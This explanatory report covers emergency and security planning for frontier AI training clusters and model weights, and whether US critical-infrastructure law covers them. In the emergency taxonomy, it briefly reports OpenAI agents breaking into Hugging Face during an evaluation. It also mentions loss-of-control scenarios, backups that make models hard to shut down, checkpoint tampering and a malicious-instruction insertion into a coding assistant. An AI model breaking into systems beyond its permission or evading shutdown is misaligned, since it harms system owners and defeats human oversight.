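# Security and continuity planning for frontier AI training compute and model weights in emergencies

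## Training clusters, model weights and the emergencies that threaten them

Security and continuity planning for frontier AI covers the sites where companies train their most capable models and the files that store the trained models. Planners try to protect both from attackers, and they decide in advance how to carry on if war, fire, a power failure or theft affects either one. Governments have done this kind of planning for power grids and transport for decades, but it is much less clear how much of it they do for AI and how far the older methods apply.

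"Frontier AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Training, checkpoints and inference

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The model's weights are the numbers that represent those strengths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights on examples. The first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A training cluster is a large group of these chips, networked to work on one training run, at a single site or across several linked sites.

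Training produces the model's weights. The weights, the model's code and suitable chips are enough to run the model. Running it to answer requests, such as a question to a chatbot, is called inference. Any system that holds a copy of the weights is a weight store, including inference servers.

Hardware fails often at this scale. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about one every three hours. A run that had to restart from scratch each time would never finish. So the software periodically saves the state of the run as a checkpoint, and after a failure the run resumes from the last good one.

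A backup of the weights alone protects a finished model but not an unfinished training run. A checkpoint of a run in progress also includes the running record that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps for each weight. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on saving checkpoints, treats that record as essential to a successful restart. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a run resumed without it can make large or noisy jumps.

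### The sites and the companies behind them

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that by 2025 leading clusters had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. They have grown since. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. In late November 2026 it put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW). The next largest were New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

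These figures go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart dated 6 November, still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a trend in which the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The figures are also estimates, and Epoch expects the true value to be within a factor of 1.4 of its own about 80% of the time, so the order of the top three is uncertain. They cover only computing hardware, and cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50%.

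Epoch counts neighbouring buildings with one hardware owner or operator as a single data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and warns that one site may run many jobs for several users at once. A site is therefore not necessarily a single training cluster. Its megawatt figure is an upper limit on the power it could devote to one training run, and does not show that a frontier model is being trained there today.

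The name on a site is also a poor guide to who is in charge of it. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a data-centre directory, Lancium owns the Abilene campus. Crusoe, a developer, built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. The local utility is AEP Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the site, lists Crusoe as the operator and describes a grid connection backed by large gas generation on the campus. Presumably, then, Crusoe would plan for floods in the buildings, Oracle would supply spare chips, AEP Texas would repair the power line, and OpenAI would decide how often and where to save checkpoints, so no single company could write the whole emergency plan alone.

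Colossus 2 has a shorter chain, but an emergency there could involve rival developers and the authorities of two states. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users: SpaceXAI itself, its competitor Anthropic, and Cursor, which makes coding software. The gas turbines that power the site are across the state border in Mississippi.

### What it takes to copy each asset

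The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes each. For a model of one trillion parameters:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

Two terabytes of model weights fit on one ordinary portable drive. A 100-gigabit link, which is common in data centres, carries 100 billion bits a second. At 8 bits to a byte, two terabytes is 16 × 10¹² bits, so the transfer takes 16 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹¹ = 160 seconds if the link runs at full speed.

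The saved state of a training run is larger than the weights alone. In the common setup that Han and colleagues describe, the 16-bit weights take 2 bytes per parameter. The optimizer also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages, which take 4 bytes each. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, seven times the size of the weights. *LLMTailor* gives the same ratio as a minimum.

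| File | Bytes per parameter | Size | Time on a 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 trillion parameters | 2 | 2 TB | 2 min 40 s |
| Saved training state, 1 trillion parameters | 14 | 14 TB | 18 min 40 s |
| Kimi K3 as released, 2.8 trillion parameters | about 0.56 | 1.56 TB | 2 min 5 s |

The last row is Kimi K3, a real model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports a download of 1.56 TB. That is well under 2 bytes per parameter because Moonshot stores the numbers in a compressed 4-bit format, as iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* explains. Two bytes is therefore a cautious figure, and a model with more parameters does not always have a larger file.

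Unlike model weights, a training cluster cannot be quickly copied or moved. Epoch puts the capital cost of the Abilene cluster at $31.2 billion. Builders began clearing land there in May 2024, the first building came into operation about 16 months later, and the site reached its full 824 MW only around the start of November 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that training clusters can be built wherever enough power is available, but once built they stay where they are. Their owners cannot hide them either, since Epoch finds such sites from public permits and satellite images, though the images do not show where the weights are.

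Using stolen weights is also much cheaper than producing them. According to iGeeksBlog, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, and a leading cluster has more than a thousand times that number. The Institute for Progress notes more generally that an adversary could deploy a stolen model with relatively modest investment. A third target for theft is the know-how that went into the training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that such insights sit in code, documents and people's heads and that some can leak in a brief conversation, whereas the weights form a single digital object. An operator can therefore guard the weights and back them up.

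### Why security and continuity are different aims

Information security has three classic goals. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies the asset without permission. Integrity means that no person or fault alters it unnoticed. Availability means that authorized users can use it when they need it.

Availability matters most for a training cluster, which is useless without power, while confidentiality matters most for model weights. Someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place and working, so the theft can happen without interrupting service, and backups can't undo it. Destroying one copy of the weights does little harm if another survives. If none survives, the developer has to train the model again, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

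Keeping more copies of the weights makes losing them all less likely but theft more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each weight store has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction each year, all independent of one another. With *n* stores, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ and the chance of losing every copy is 0.01ⁿ. Going from one store to three raises the chance of theft from 1% to almost 3% and lowers the chance of total loss from 1% to one in a million.

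The first one or two extra copies therefore provide nearly all the available continuity, and each later copy mostly adds exposure. The conflict over backups may be smaller than it first looks, because a widely used model's weights are already stored on many inference servers. This reasoning would fail if the risks to each copy were not independent. Two copies on one campus can burn in the same fire, and one stolen administrator's password may give access to every copy.

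Backups can preserve the availability of model weights without preserving their integrity. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as secretly interfering with a system's development to influence its behaviour, for instance by inserting hidden code. If someone alters a checkpoint and the backup system copies it everywhere, the developer has many copies available, all of them compromised. To protect integrity, a continuity plan has to keep older copies and include a way to tell clean copies from altered ones.

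Continuity planning sets two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time until a function is restored. The recovery point objective is the maximum acceptable loss of recent work, measured in time. A shop that backs up its sales records every midnight has in effect accepted a recovery point objective of one day. If it can trade again within four hours of a crash, it meets a four-hour recovery time objective.

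For a training run, the recovery point is the easier target. It depends on how often the software saves a checkpoint to a place that the same disaster cannot reach. Han and colleagues note that copies in the memory of neighbouring machines are lost when a whole rack fails, and that only remote storage survives. By the arithmetic above, a trillion-parameter run could send its full state off the site every hour over one 100-gigabit link, using the link a third of the time. Losing an hour of work across the whole Abilene site would cost about $0.9 million before electricity, if its $31.2 billion is spread over four years, the period the Institute for Progress uses for such hardware.

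The recovery time is harder, because it depends on finding another cluster. According to the Institute for Progress, chips are so expensive compared with power that operators aim to run them close to full capacity around the clock. Epoch estimates that sites typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity, but the unused capacity is scattered across working sites rather than available as a spare cluster. A developer that can displace other work may wait only days, while one that has to build a cluster may wait well over a year, judging by Abilene. The replacement will seldom have the same layout, but *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that let a run resume on a different arrangement of chips.

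A finished model is simpler to recover because its weights no longer change. Any intact copy is up to date, and the recovery time depends on how soon the developer can find enough inference chips.

### Four kinds of emergency

The emergencies that matter for these assets differ in where the trouble starts.

- Deliberate attack: someone sets out to destroy, disable, corrupt or steal the asset, as in the strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026.
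- Accident or natural disaster: nobody intends the damage, as when a fire breaks out in a battery installation like the one at Colossus 2.
- Failure of supply: the building stands, but power, cooling, network connections or spare parts give out, as when a cooling fault stops a whole rack of machines at once.
- An incident in which the AI system is itself the source of harm, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

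These categories can overlap. If saboteurs bring down a transmission line, the attack on the grid company causes a supply failure at the data centre the line serves. Emergencies are classified by their original cause where it is known, but in the first hour the site's operators may know only that the power is out, and their first steps will be much the same whatever the cause.

A more important difference is that the fourth kind of emergency may require stopping the system urgently, because the system itself is doing the damage. After an attack, a fire or a blackout, the aim is to get it running again. Spare copies, automatic restarts and the ability to resume a run on somebody else's chips all help with continuity, but they also make a model harder to switch off. The most extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's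 control with no clear path to regaining it. Even a much smaller incident would make shutdown difficult at a shared site such as Colossus 2, where cutting the power because of one user's model would also stop the other two users' work.

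## When an asset counts as critical infrastructure

American law defines critical infrastructure by the harm that losing it would cause. The definition, enacted in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 and now in the U.S. Code, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual" so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, economic security, public health or safety. A regional power grid clearly qualifies because hospitals and water pumps depend on it, but a toy factory doesn't, because even a fire that ruined its owner would not do that kind of harm to the country.

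Virtual assets can qualify under this definition, so model weights are not excluded merely for being digital. The harm must come from the asset's incapacity or destruction, meaning that it no longer works or no longer exists. The definition sets no threshold in dollars, deaths or days for a "debilitating" impact, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

### From assets to sectors

The definition applies to systems and assets, but federal agencies organize much of their work by sector. There are 16 sectors, including water and communications, and each has a lead agency called its sector risk management agency. The lead agency assesses the sector's risks, shares threat information with its companies and supports them after an incident. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates this work across the sectors, according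 to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*.

CISA's framework for deciding whether to add a sector appears in a report by the Department of Homeland Security (2021). It consists of five questions:

1. Do the assets, systems or networks in the proposed sector belong together?
2. Do they provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, health or safety?
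4. Does the sector face risks that existing policies and agencies do not fully address?
5. Do its companies and agencies need a partnership beyond the ones they already have?

Many people now cite a shorter version with four questions, which merges the first two into a test of coherence. The department recommends a proposed sector only if the answer to every question is yes, although it describes the process as a deliberation and "not a fixed algorithm".

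The third question is nearly the same as the statute's wording, but the statute has no equivalent of the fourth and fifth. An asset can therefore be vital under the statute and still not get its own sector if an agency already looks after it.

The President decides whether to change the list. According to the copy of the statute on congress.wiki, the Secretary of Homeland Security must re-evaluate the list at least once every five years. The department dated its first evaluation 12 November 2021. If the five years run from that date, the next is due by November 2026.

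### Critical technology is a different list

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* reported that data centres were no longer among the government's "critical" technologies. The report was based on the updated list of critical and emerging technologies in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). The list has 14 categories, down from 18, according to CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*, and data centres and advanced cloud services no longer have their own entries.

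This change does not affect whether data centres are critical infrastructure. Federal agencies use the technology list to decide where the United States should keep a lead in research and development, whereas a sector designation is based on the harm that would result if existing systems failed. The technology list includes hypersonic missiles but not water systems, which are critical infrastructure. The same revision also removed grid integration, according to CADE, but the power grid is still critical infrastructure.

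Even as a list of research priorities, it shows no loss of interest in AI, since it includes foundation models (large general-purpose models), AI security and supercomputing for AI. TechRadar itself notes that an entry on data storage and security seems to cover the apparent omission.

### The case for an AI sector

The fullest argument for designating AI is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, which the Washington nonprofit published in August 2026. It follows the four-question version of CISA's framework, and its argument goes roughly like this:

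- Premise 1: AI development, computing, hardware and delivery form one coherent sector.
- Premise 2: Government, the military and other critical sectors depend on AI.
- Premise 3: A few companies supply the models, so one failure could spread widely and do debilitating harm.
- Premise 4: No existing agency or set of rules covers the risks peculiar to AI.
- Premise 5: Designation would bring coordination that the companies cannot achieve alone.
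- Conclusion: The President should designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

The first premise rests on a four-part definition of the AI sector. "Brains" are the models, their weights and the organizations that develop them. "Brawn" is the computing infrastructure, including data centres. "Building blocks" are the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and "benefit delivery" is the platforms customers use to access the models. Other infrastructure counts as part of the sector if it is built specifically for AI computing, so a gas plant on a data-centre campus would be both AI and energy infrastructure.

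The proposed sector is very broad, including both chip factories and software laboratories, which have different owners, hazards and regulators. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, says in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the proposed ecosystem includes many industries that are already critical. The group can reply that CISA's framework requires only a common function. It also proposes a shorter list of "systemically important" entities within the sector, which would get help first. CISA and the federal standards institute, NIST, would help decide who belongs to the sector by classifying AI systems according to how advanced they are, their purpose, which sector uses them and how much they could affect health, safety and security.

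### Dependence on running models

Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the second premise mainly with figures on use. Federal AI contracts grew by almost 150% in the year to August 2023, to $675 million. In a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. The group also cites AI's use in military targeting, bank fraud detection and power grid maintenance.

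These figures show that people use AI often, but not what would happen if it stopped working. Some of the examples also have little to do with frontier models. The group notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and that researchers have long applied machine learning to grid data. Those systems could presumably keep running if every frontier developer shut down.

A more basic objection is that users depend on inference, not training. No hospital or bank is using a model that is still in training, and if every training run in the country stopped tonight, the models already in service would still answer requests tomorrow. The group claims that losing 0.1% of data packets on a network can stall a training run, but such a stall would not interrupt the models already in service.

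Many sites both train and run models, and an operator that loses a training cluster may replace it with chips taken from inference. Government policy is also increasing dependence on deployed models. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, September 2026) reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted this integration. Both points make a good case for protecting inference, but a much weaker one for protecting a site that only trains models.

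### Evidence of cascading harm

The third premise needs evidence that a failure would spread. A House homeland security subcommittee heard some of this evidence on 29 April 2026, at a hearing on data centres, telecommunications and space systems. The witnesses included Visner (2026), who chairs an organization that shares threat information among space companies, and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank.

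Montgomery described a fault in October 2025 in the system that translates internet names into addresses in one region of Amazon's cloud. The outage lasted less than a day, but it disrupted payment apps, banks, AT&T and Delta Air Lines and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. He also described Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres in March 2026. The first strike did little to disrupt services, but after the second, millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not use transport, food delivery and financial services.

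Both events show that a cloud data centre can be vital, but the customers lost ordinary computing such as databases and payment systems, so neither event shows a frontier model's failure taking down other services. The closest case to a cascade through AI software in the group's report is a near miss from July 2025, when an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

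The reply is that the statute covers harm that "would" follow, so planners need not wait for a disaster. NIST has also warned that when many sectors rely on the same model, they may all fail in the same way at once. That is a sound reason to investigate. But the third premise, though well supported for cloud computing, is still largely a forecast for frontier AI.

### Who is already in charge

Supporters of designation often say that nobody is responsible for data centres. At the April hearing, subcommittee chairman Rep. Andy Ogles complained that the current framework does not make clear which agency should understand the risk or lead the response, according to ClearanceJobs. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further and concludes that no federal agency is responsible.

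According to Montgomery, data centres and cloud infrastructure already fall partly under the information technology sector and partly under communications, and CISA is the lead agency for both. A company that was attacked would therefore have an agency to call, but it would have much more trouble finding a current plan. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015, and the last finished national plan dates from 2013. CISA gave government auditors a newer communications plan in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find a public copy.

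He urged Congress to make space systems the 17th sector, but for data centres he asked only that CISA explain where they fit in the existing ones. Officials may not need a new sector to bring in AI companies. Hayden told CyberScoop that under ANCHOR-CI, a partnership programme the department launched in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use this power to place OpenAI or Anthropic in the information technology sector without a presidential decision.

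The group would reply that the existing sectors cover buildings and networks but not hazards specific to models, such as poisoned training data or stolen weights. This seems right, but it only supports giving an agency new expertise, which the agency could use just as well within an existing sector.

### What a designation would add

Designation gives companies access to federal help, much of it free. CyberScoop lists incident response, help keeping operations running, security software and tailored threat intelligence. Americans for Responsible Innovation also lists a lead agency for AI, a place in the national risk plan and intelligence estimates of threats to the sector. The clearest new burden is that companies would have to report cyber incidents under a 2022 law.

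Designation as critical infrastructure adds little power to compel anyone. CISA's framework treats the sectors as voluntary partnerships, and Montgomery stressed that his proposal for space was not about regulation. The group seems to accept this, since it separately asks Congress to have CISA work with AI companies on enforceable security standards. Binding rules for weight security would require Congress to take that second step.

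Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik argues in SC Media that AI should be designated as critical infrastructure now, but he fears a "compliance ceiling", where companies satisfy a checklist and then stop. He prefers an emphasis on recovery over checklists, though he is not neutral, because Rubrik sells data-recovery products.

A more immediate difficulty is that CISA may not have enough staff to do the work. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration. The agency also left its chief AI officer post empty. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA was not among the agencies with early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company says is unusually good at finding software flaws.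 CISA has since begun hiring and plans to recruit about 600 people over a year.

A designation is worth little without working institutions behind it, as the Trump administration has already shown. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". In 2025 the department suspended the advisory council that gave companies legal protection when they discussed vulnerabilities with officials, though all 16 sectors kept their status. Montgomery testified that sector leaders then cancelled meetings and withheld findings from a working group.

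### The precedent of space and the bioeconomy

The federal government has already considered adding critical infrastructure sectors for space and for the bioeconomy, meaning industries based on biology and biotechnology. The Department of Homeland Security recommended in 2021 that CISA evaluate both possible sectors, and President Biden passed the findings to Congress in the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022). In April 2024 he signed a new national security memorandum on critical infrastructure, which kept the same 16 sectors, according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024).

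Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes senior officials' reasons for not making space or the bioeconomy a separate critical infrastructure sector. Space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and the risks to the bioeconomy "were not unique enough". The group argues that neither objection applies to AI, because no existing authority can adequately address its risks and its threats have no parallel elsewhere.

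The first half of this answer is weak. The officials said they objected to a space sector because space spans many other sectors, and the group's main argument for an AI sector is that AI does too. The group attributes the refusal to the role of existing regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which has authority over satellite communications, but the officials didn't give that reason.

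The evidence that other sectors depend on space was also stronger than it is for AI. Visner told Congress that satellites provide timing for the power grid, navigation for ships and aircraft, and timestamps for financial transactions. Russia attacked a commercial satellite system the day before it invaded Ukraine. This was not enough to make space a separate sector, so surveys of how often officials use chatbots are unlikely to be enough for AI. Montgomery argues that space needs a lead agency precisely because it is entangled with other sectors. The same could be true of AI, but that argument did not prevail in 2024.

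The second half is more convincing, because AI does face some unusual threats. The group lists poisoned training data, theft of weights and distillation, in which somebody copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times. But theft and distillation leave the original model running. Fires, missile strikes and power failures do cause shutdowns, but they threaten every data centre. The group therefore has good evidence of both unusual risks and debilitating disruption, but mostly from different events. Poisoned data is a partial exception, since a corrupted model may no longer be able to do its job.

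The precedent is not binding, and the Trump administration has announced a review of critical-infrastructure policy that includes the 2024 memorandum. The review might still reach the same answer for bureaucratic reasons. Hayden told CyberScoop that the attempt to create a space sector ran into the problem of finding an owner, and he expects a similar turf war over AI, where the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles.

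### CISA's turn towards specific assets

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has shown little interest in a critical infrastructure sector for AI. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that he described AI as something that critical infrastructure produces. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, naming data centres and communications infrastructure.

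He also said CISA was moving from classifying whole sectors to classifying the particular systems whose disruption would do the most harm, which he called "crown jewels". In September 2026 he told a conference that the government cannot protect every system equally, according to MeriTalk. Under this approach, the owner of a large AI site would have to show what depends on that site, and belonging to an important industry would count for less.

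### Three test cases

The table applies the statutory wording to three hypothetical events to show what it covers. The last column assumes that the President has created an AI sector using the group's four-part definition.

| Event | What stops | Does the asset meet the definition by itself? | Would an AI sector include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt training site with no users burns down | One developer's training runs | Probably not | Yes |
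| A site of the same size that serves military and hospital users fails | Services in use at that moment | Yes, unless other sites can take over | Yes |
| Someone copies the weights of an unreleased model | Nothing | No | Yes |

The fire has destroyed the training site. A gigawatt site is worth about $38 billion at the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. But the owner, its lenders and its insurers would bear most of that loss, and no patient or soldier would lose a service. If the developer kept a recent checkpoint elsewhere, the training run could resume from it.

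A year's delay for one developer is hard to call debilitating while its American rivals carry on, though it arguably harms national security, since the White House strategy treats a competitive advantage in military AI as a priority. The loss could be debilitating if an enemy destroyed every large training site at once. The statute covers "systems" as well as assets, so the country's training clusters might qualify together as critical infrastructure even though no single one does.

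The site with military and hospital users is the easiest case. It doesn't have to burn down, because incapacity is enough, and a long power cut would do. The difficulty is that its criticality depends on what the operator has elsewhere. Suppose an operator has *n* equal sites, each using a fraction *u* of its capacity, and one fails. The others can absorb all the displaced work if their spare capacity is at least as large as the load that was running on the lost site:

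(*n* − 1)(1 − *u*) ≥ *u*, which simplifies to *u* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

An operator with five sites can lose one without turning any users away if each site normally runs at 80% of capacity or less. With two sites, the limit is 50%. The operator needs much less spare capacity if it is willing to cut off ordinary users. For example, two sites running at 90% carry 1.8 sites' worth of work, so if one fails, the other can keep serving every essential user as long as those users account for no more than 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 55%, of that work.

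The same building could therefore be vital to one company and dispensable to another. The calculation assumes that any site can serve any user, which may not be true for military work that has to stay on classified systems. It also shows why the Congressional Research Service distinguishes approaches that start from assets from those that start from functions. Hospitals, for example, need the model to respond, regardless of which building it runs in.

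The copied weights fall outside the definition because the original file is intact and the model still works. Calling the developer's loss of exclusive control a kind of incapacity would stretch the word a long way. The harm could still be the worst of the three if the thief used the model to attack a power grid, but the incapacitated critical infrastructure would then be the grid, and the weights would be a means of attack.

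Past practice offers some support for counting model weights as critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* suggests that the chemical industry was added to the American list primarily because its plants could supply material for a weapon of mass destruction or endanger people living nearby. The risk of stolen chemicals therefore seems to have been part of the reason, even though theft leaves the plant working and so doesn't fit the word "destruction" in the definition as an explosion would. The same report warns that a fluid definition produces a growing list and forces the government to choose among its entries.

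Model weights could also gain federal protection against theft indirectly. According to the Department of Homeland Security, a lead agency's duties include recommending measures against the "destruction, compromise, and disruption" of assets in its sector. "Compromise" covers copying a file. If AI became a sector because of the services people use, its lead agency could work on weight theft too, even though the weights of an unreleased model would never have qualified by themselves. Andersen's approach of identifying the systems whose disruption would do the most harm would probably exclude those weights.

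## Which AI assets governments have designated so far

Governments can designate a sector, a company, a building or a service, and that choice largely determines what the designation does for AI. Designating a sector doesn't identify which buildings matter. If a government designates a company, officials may know whom to call in an emergency but not which of its sites to protect first. For each country, the comparison below therefore covers what is designated, whether the rules single out training clusters, whether they extend to model weights, and what duties or help come with designation.

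Governments usually publish the rules for designating critical assets but keep the list itself secret, because it would show attackers which losses would do the most harm. Officials may have designated an AI site and told only its owner, so the lack of a public record does not mean that a site is undesignated.

### The American sectors

National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden signed in April 2024, organizes critical infrastructure by sector. Before it was signed, a council of 30 federal departments and agencies reviewed the existing sectors and considered adding new ones, removing some and changing the boundaries of others, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. The council reached a consensus, and the number stayed at 16. AI was not one of them, and in August 2026 CyberScoop was still reporting on a campaign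 to add it.

A company's sector depends on its business, and sector boundaries are vague. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* describes the vagueness as a practical problem because the 2022 incident-reporting law applies by sector. CISA's proposed rules would cover a company in one of the 16 sectors if it exceeds a small-business limit or meets criteria specific to its sector. CISA estimates that more than 300,000 organizations would qualify and would have 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

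OpenAI and Anthropic are too big for the small-business exemption, so the incident reporting rules that CISA proposed in April 2024 would apply to them if they count as information technology companies, which seems likely. The proposed rules also treat a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, so a theft of model weights could have to be reported even if the model kept running. But the company would only have to tell the government afterwards, and would not have to protect the weights in any particular way. Lawyers expected the final rules in autumn 2026.

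### The secret list of important organizations

NSM-22 also required CISA to compile a list of "systemically important entities". These are organizations that "own, operate or otherwise control critical infrastructure" whose disruption could cause nationally significant and cascading harm, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Freshfields. Federal agencies use the list to decide who gets risk information and operational help first. The list is not public, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*.

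An AI developer could be on this list today. The lack of public signs is very weak evidence that none is, since outsiders would see nothing either way.

Even a leaked copy of the list would leave much unclear, because its entries are organizations rather than individual sites. At Abilene, for instance, Lancium, Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI might each count as owning, operating or controlling critical infrastructure. If Oracle were listed, it could be because of the databases it runs for banks and hospitals, so its listing wouldn't show that CISA had ever considered the training cluster in Texas.

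According to CISA, the list also satisfies a requirement of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in 2013. That order barred the department from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. If CISA still applies this exclusion, it could not list ChatGPT, which is a consumer service, but it could perhaps list a company for the data centres that run it.

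The federal government also keeps records of individual assets. A 2007 law requires the Department of Homeland Security to maintain a national database of vital systems and assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) finds that NSM-22 renewed emphasis on cataloguing and ranking specific assets. A training cluster could be listed individually in such a catalogue.

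An entry might not mean much, however. In 2006 the department's inspector general examined an early version of the database and found 77,069 assets, including a petting zoo and a popcorn factory. States had submitted whatever they thought important, and the database had become too indiscriminate to guide spending. A high rank would matter far more for an AI site than an entry, but officials don't publish the ranks.

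### The 2024 order on the AI supply chain

The American order closest to this subject is in the national security memorandum on AI that President Biden signed in October 2024. He told the Director of National Intelligence, together with other departments, to identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A "node" could be a chip factory, a memory supplier or a data centre. "Compromise" would cover theft as well as sabotage, so officials could have included places where model weights are stored.

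This order called for an intelligence assessment. A site's inclusion would have given its owner no new duties or right to receive help, and the owner might never have learned of it.

It is unclear whether the order still stands. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that President Trump rescinded two older directives on the security of government systems, neither of which was the 2024 AI memorandum. But a week earlier he had issued a memo on AI in the national security agencies, which covers much of the same ground as the 2024 memorandum and may have replaced it. Even if the order has lapsed, the intelligence agencies may have finished the assessment before then and kept it.

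### Data centres in the 2026 cyber strategy

The White House named data centres as critical infrastructure in its national cyber strategy of 6 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*, the strategy commits to identifying, prioritizing and hardening critical infrastructure, including data centres, the energy grid, financial and telecommunications systems, water utilities and hospitals.

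The strategy created no new sector and has only about three pages of substance, according to *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It leaves the details to later orders and, unlike the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, does not call for mandatory security requirements. It also does not distinguish data centers that train frontier models from those that host payroll records.

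The new strategy dropped a 2023 proposal that would have required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. The proposal was meant to catch hackers who rent servers, but the records would also have helped officials find out who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

The White House took data centres off its separate list of critical technologies in August. Agencies use that list for export controls, foreign investment screening and research budgets, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, so the change could affect who may invest in data-centre technology.

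### CISA's plan for 2030

On 26 October 2026 CISA published a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, the agency plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose disruption would have the worst consequences and give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". This could help a large AI site if CISA ranks it highly. It could also leave the site less prepared for a fire or cooling failure, either of which can stop a training run as completely as a foreign cyberattack can.

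Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, points out that the strategy mentions AI only briefly. According to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G*, CISA treats AI mainly as a tool to assess and deploy, and as a source of new threats. CISA has also shown some interest in protecting AI itself. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US* reports that the agency wants to lead national work on securing new technologies, including "superintelligence". Andersen has separately named the security of AI models as one of three areas where CISA should be active, but neither statement identifies an asset.

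CISA will also help the White House develop a National Risk Register to identify and quantify risks to infrastructure. A risk register lists events rather than assets. It might include a week-long failure of a major cloud region, with estimates of its likelihood and harm, without naming any building in the region. Officials could use the same method for a theft of frontier model weights, which fits poorly on a list of assets whose failure would be harmful. The register could therefore cover weights before any designation does, if officials choose to include them.

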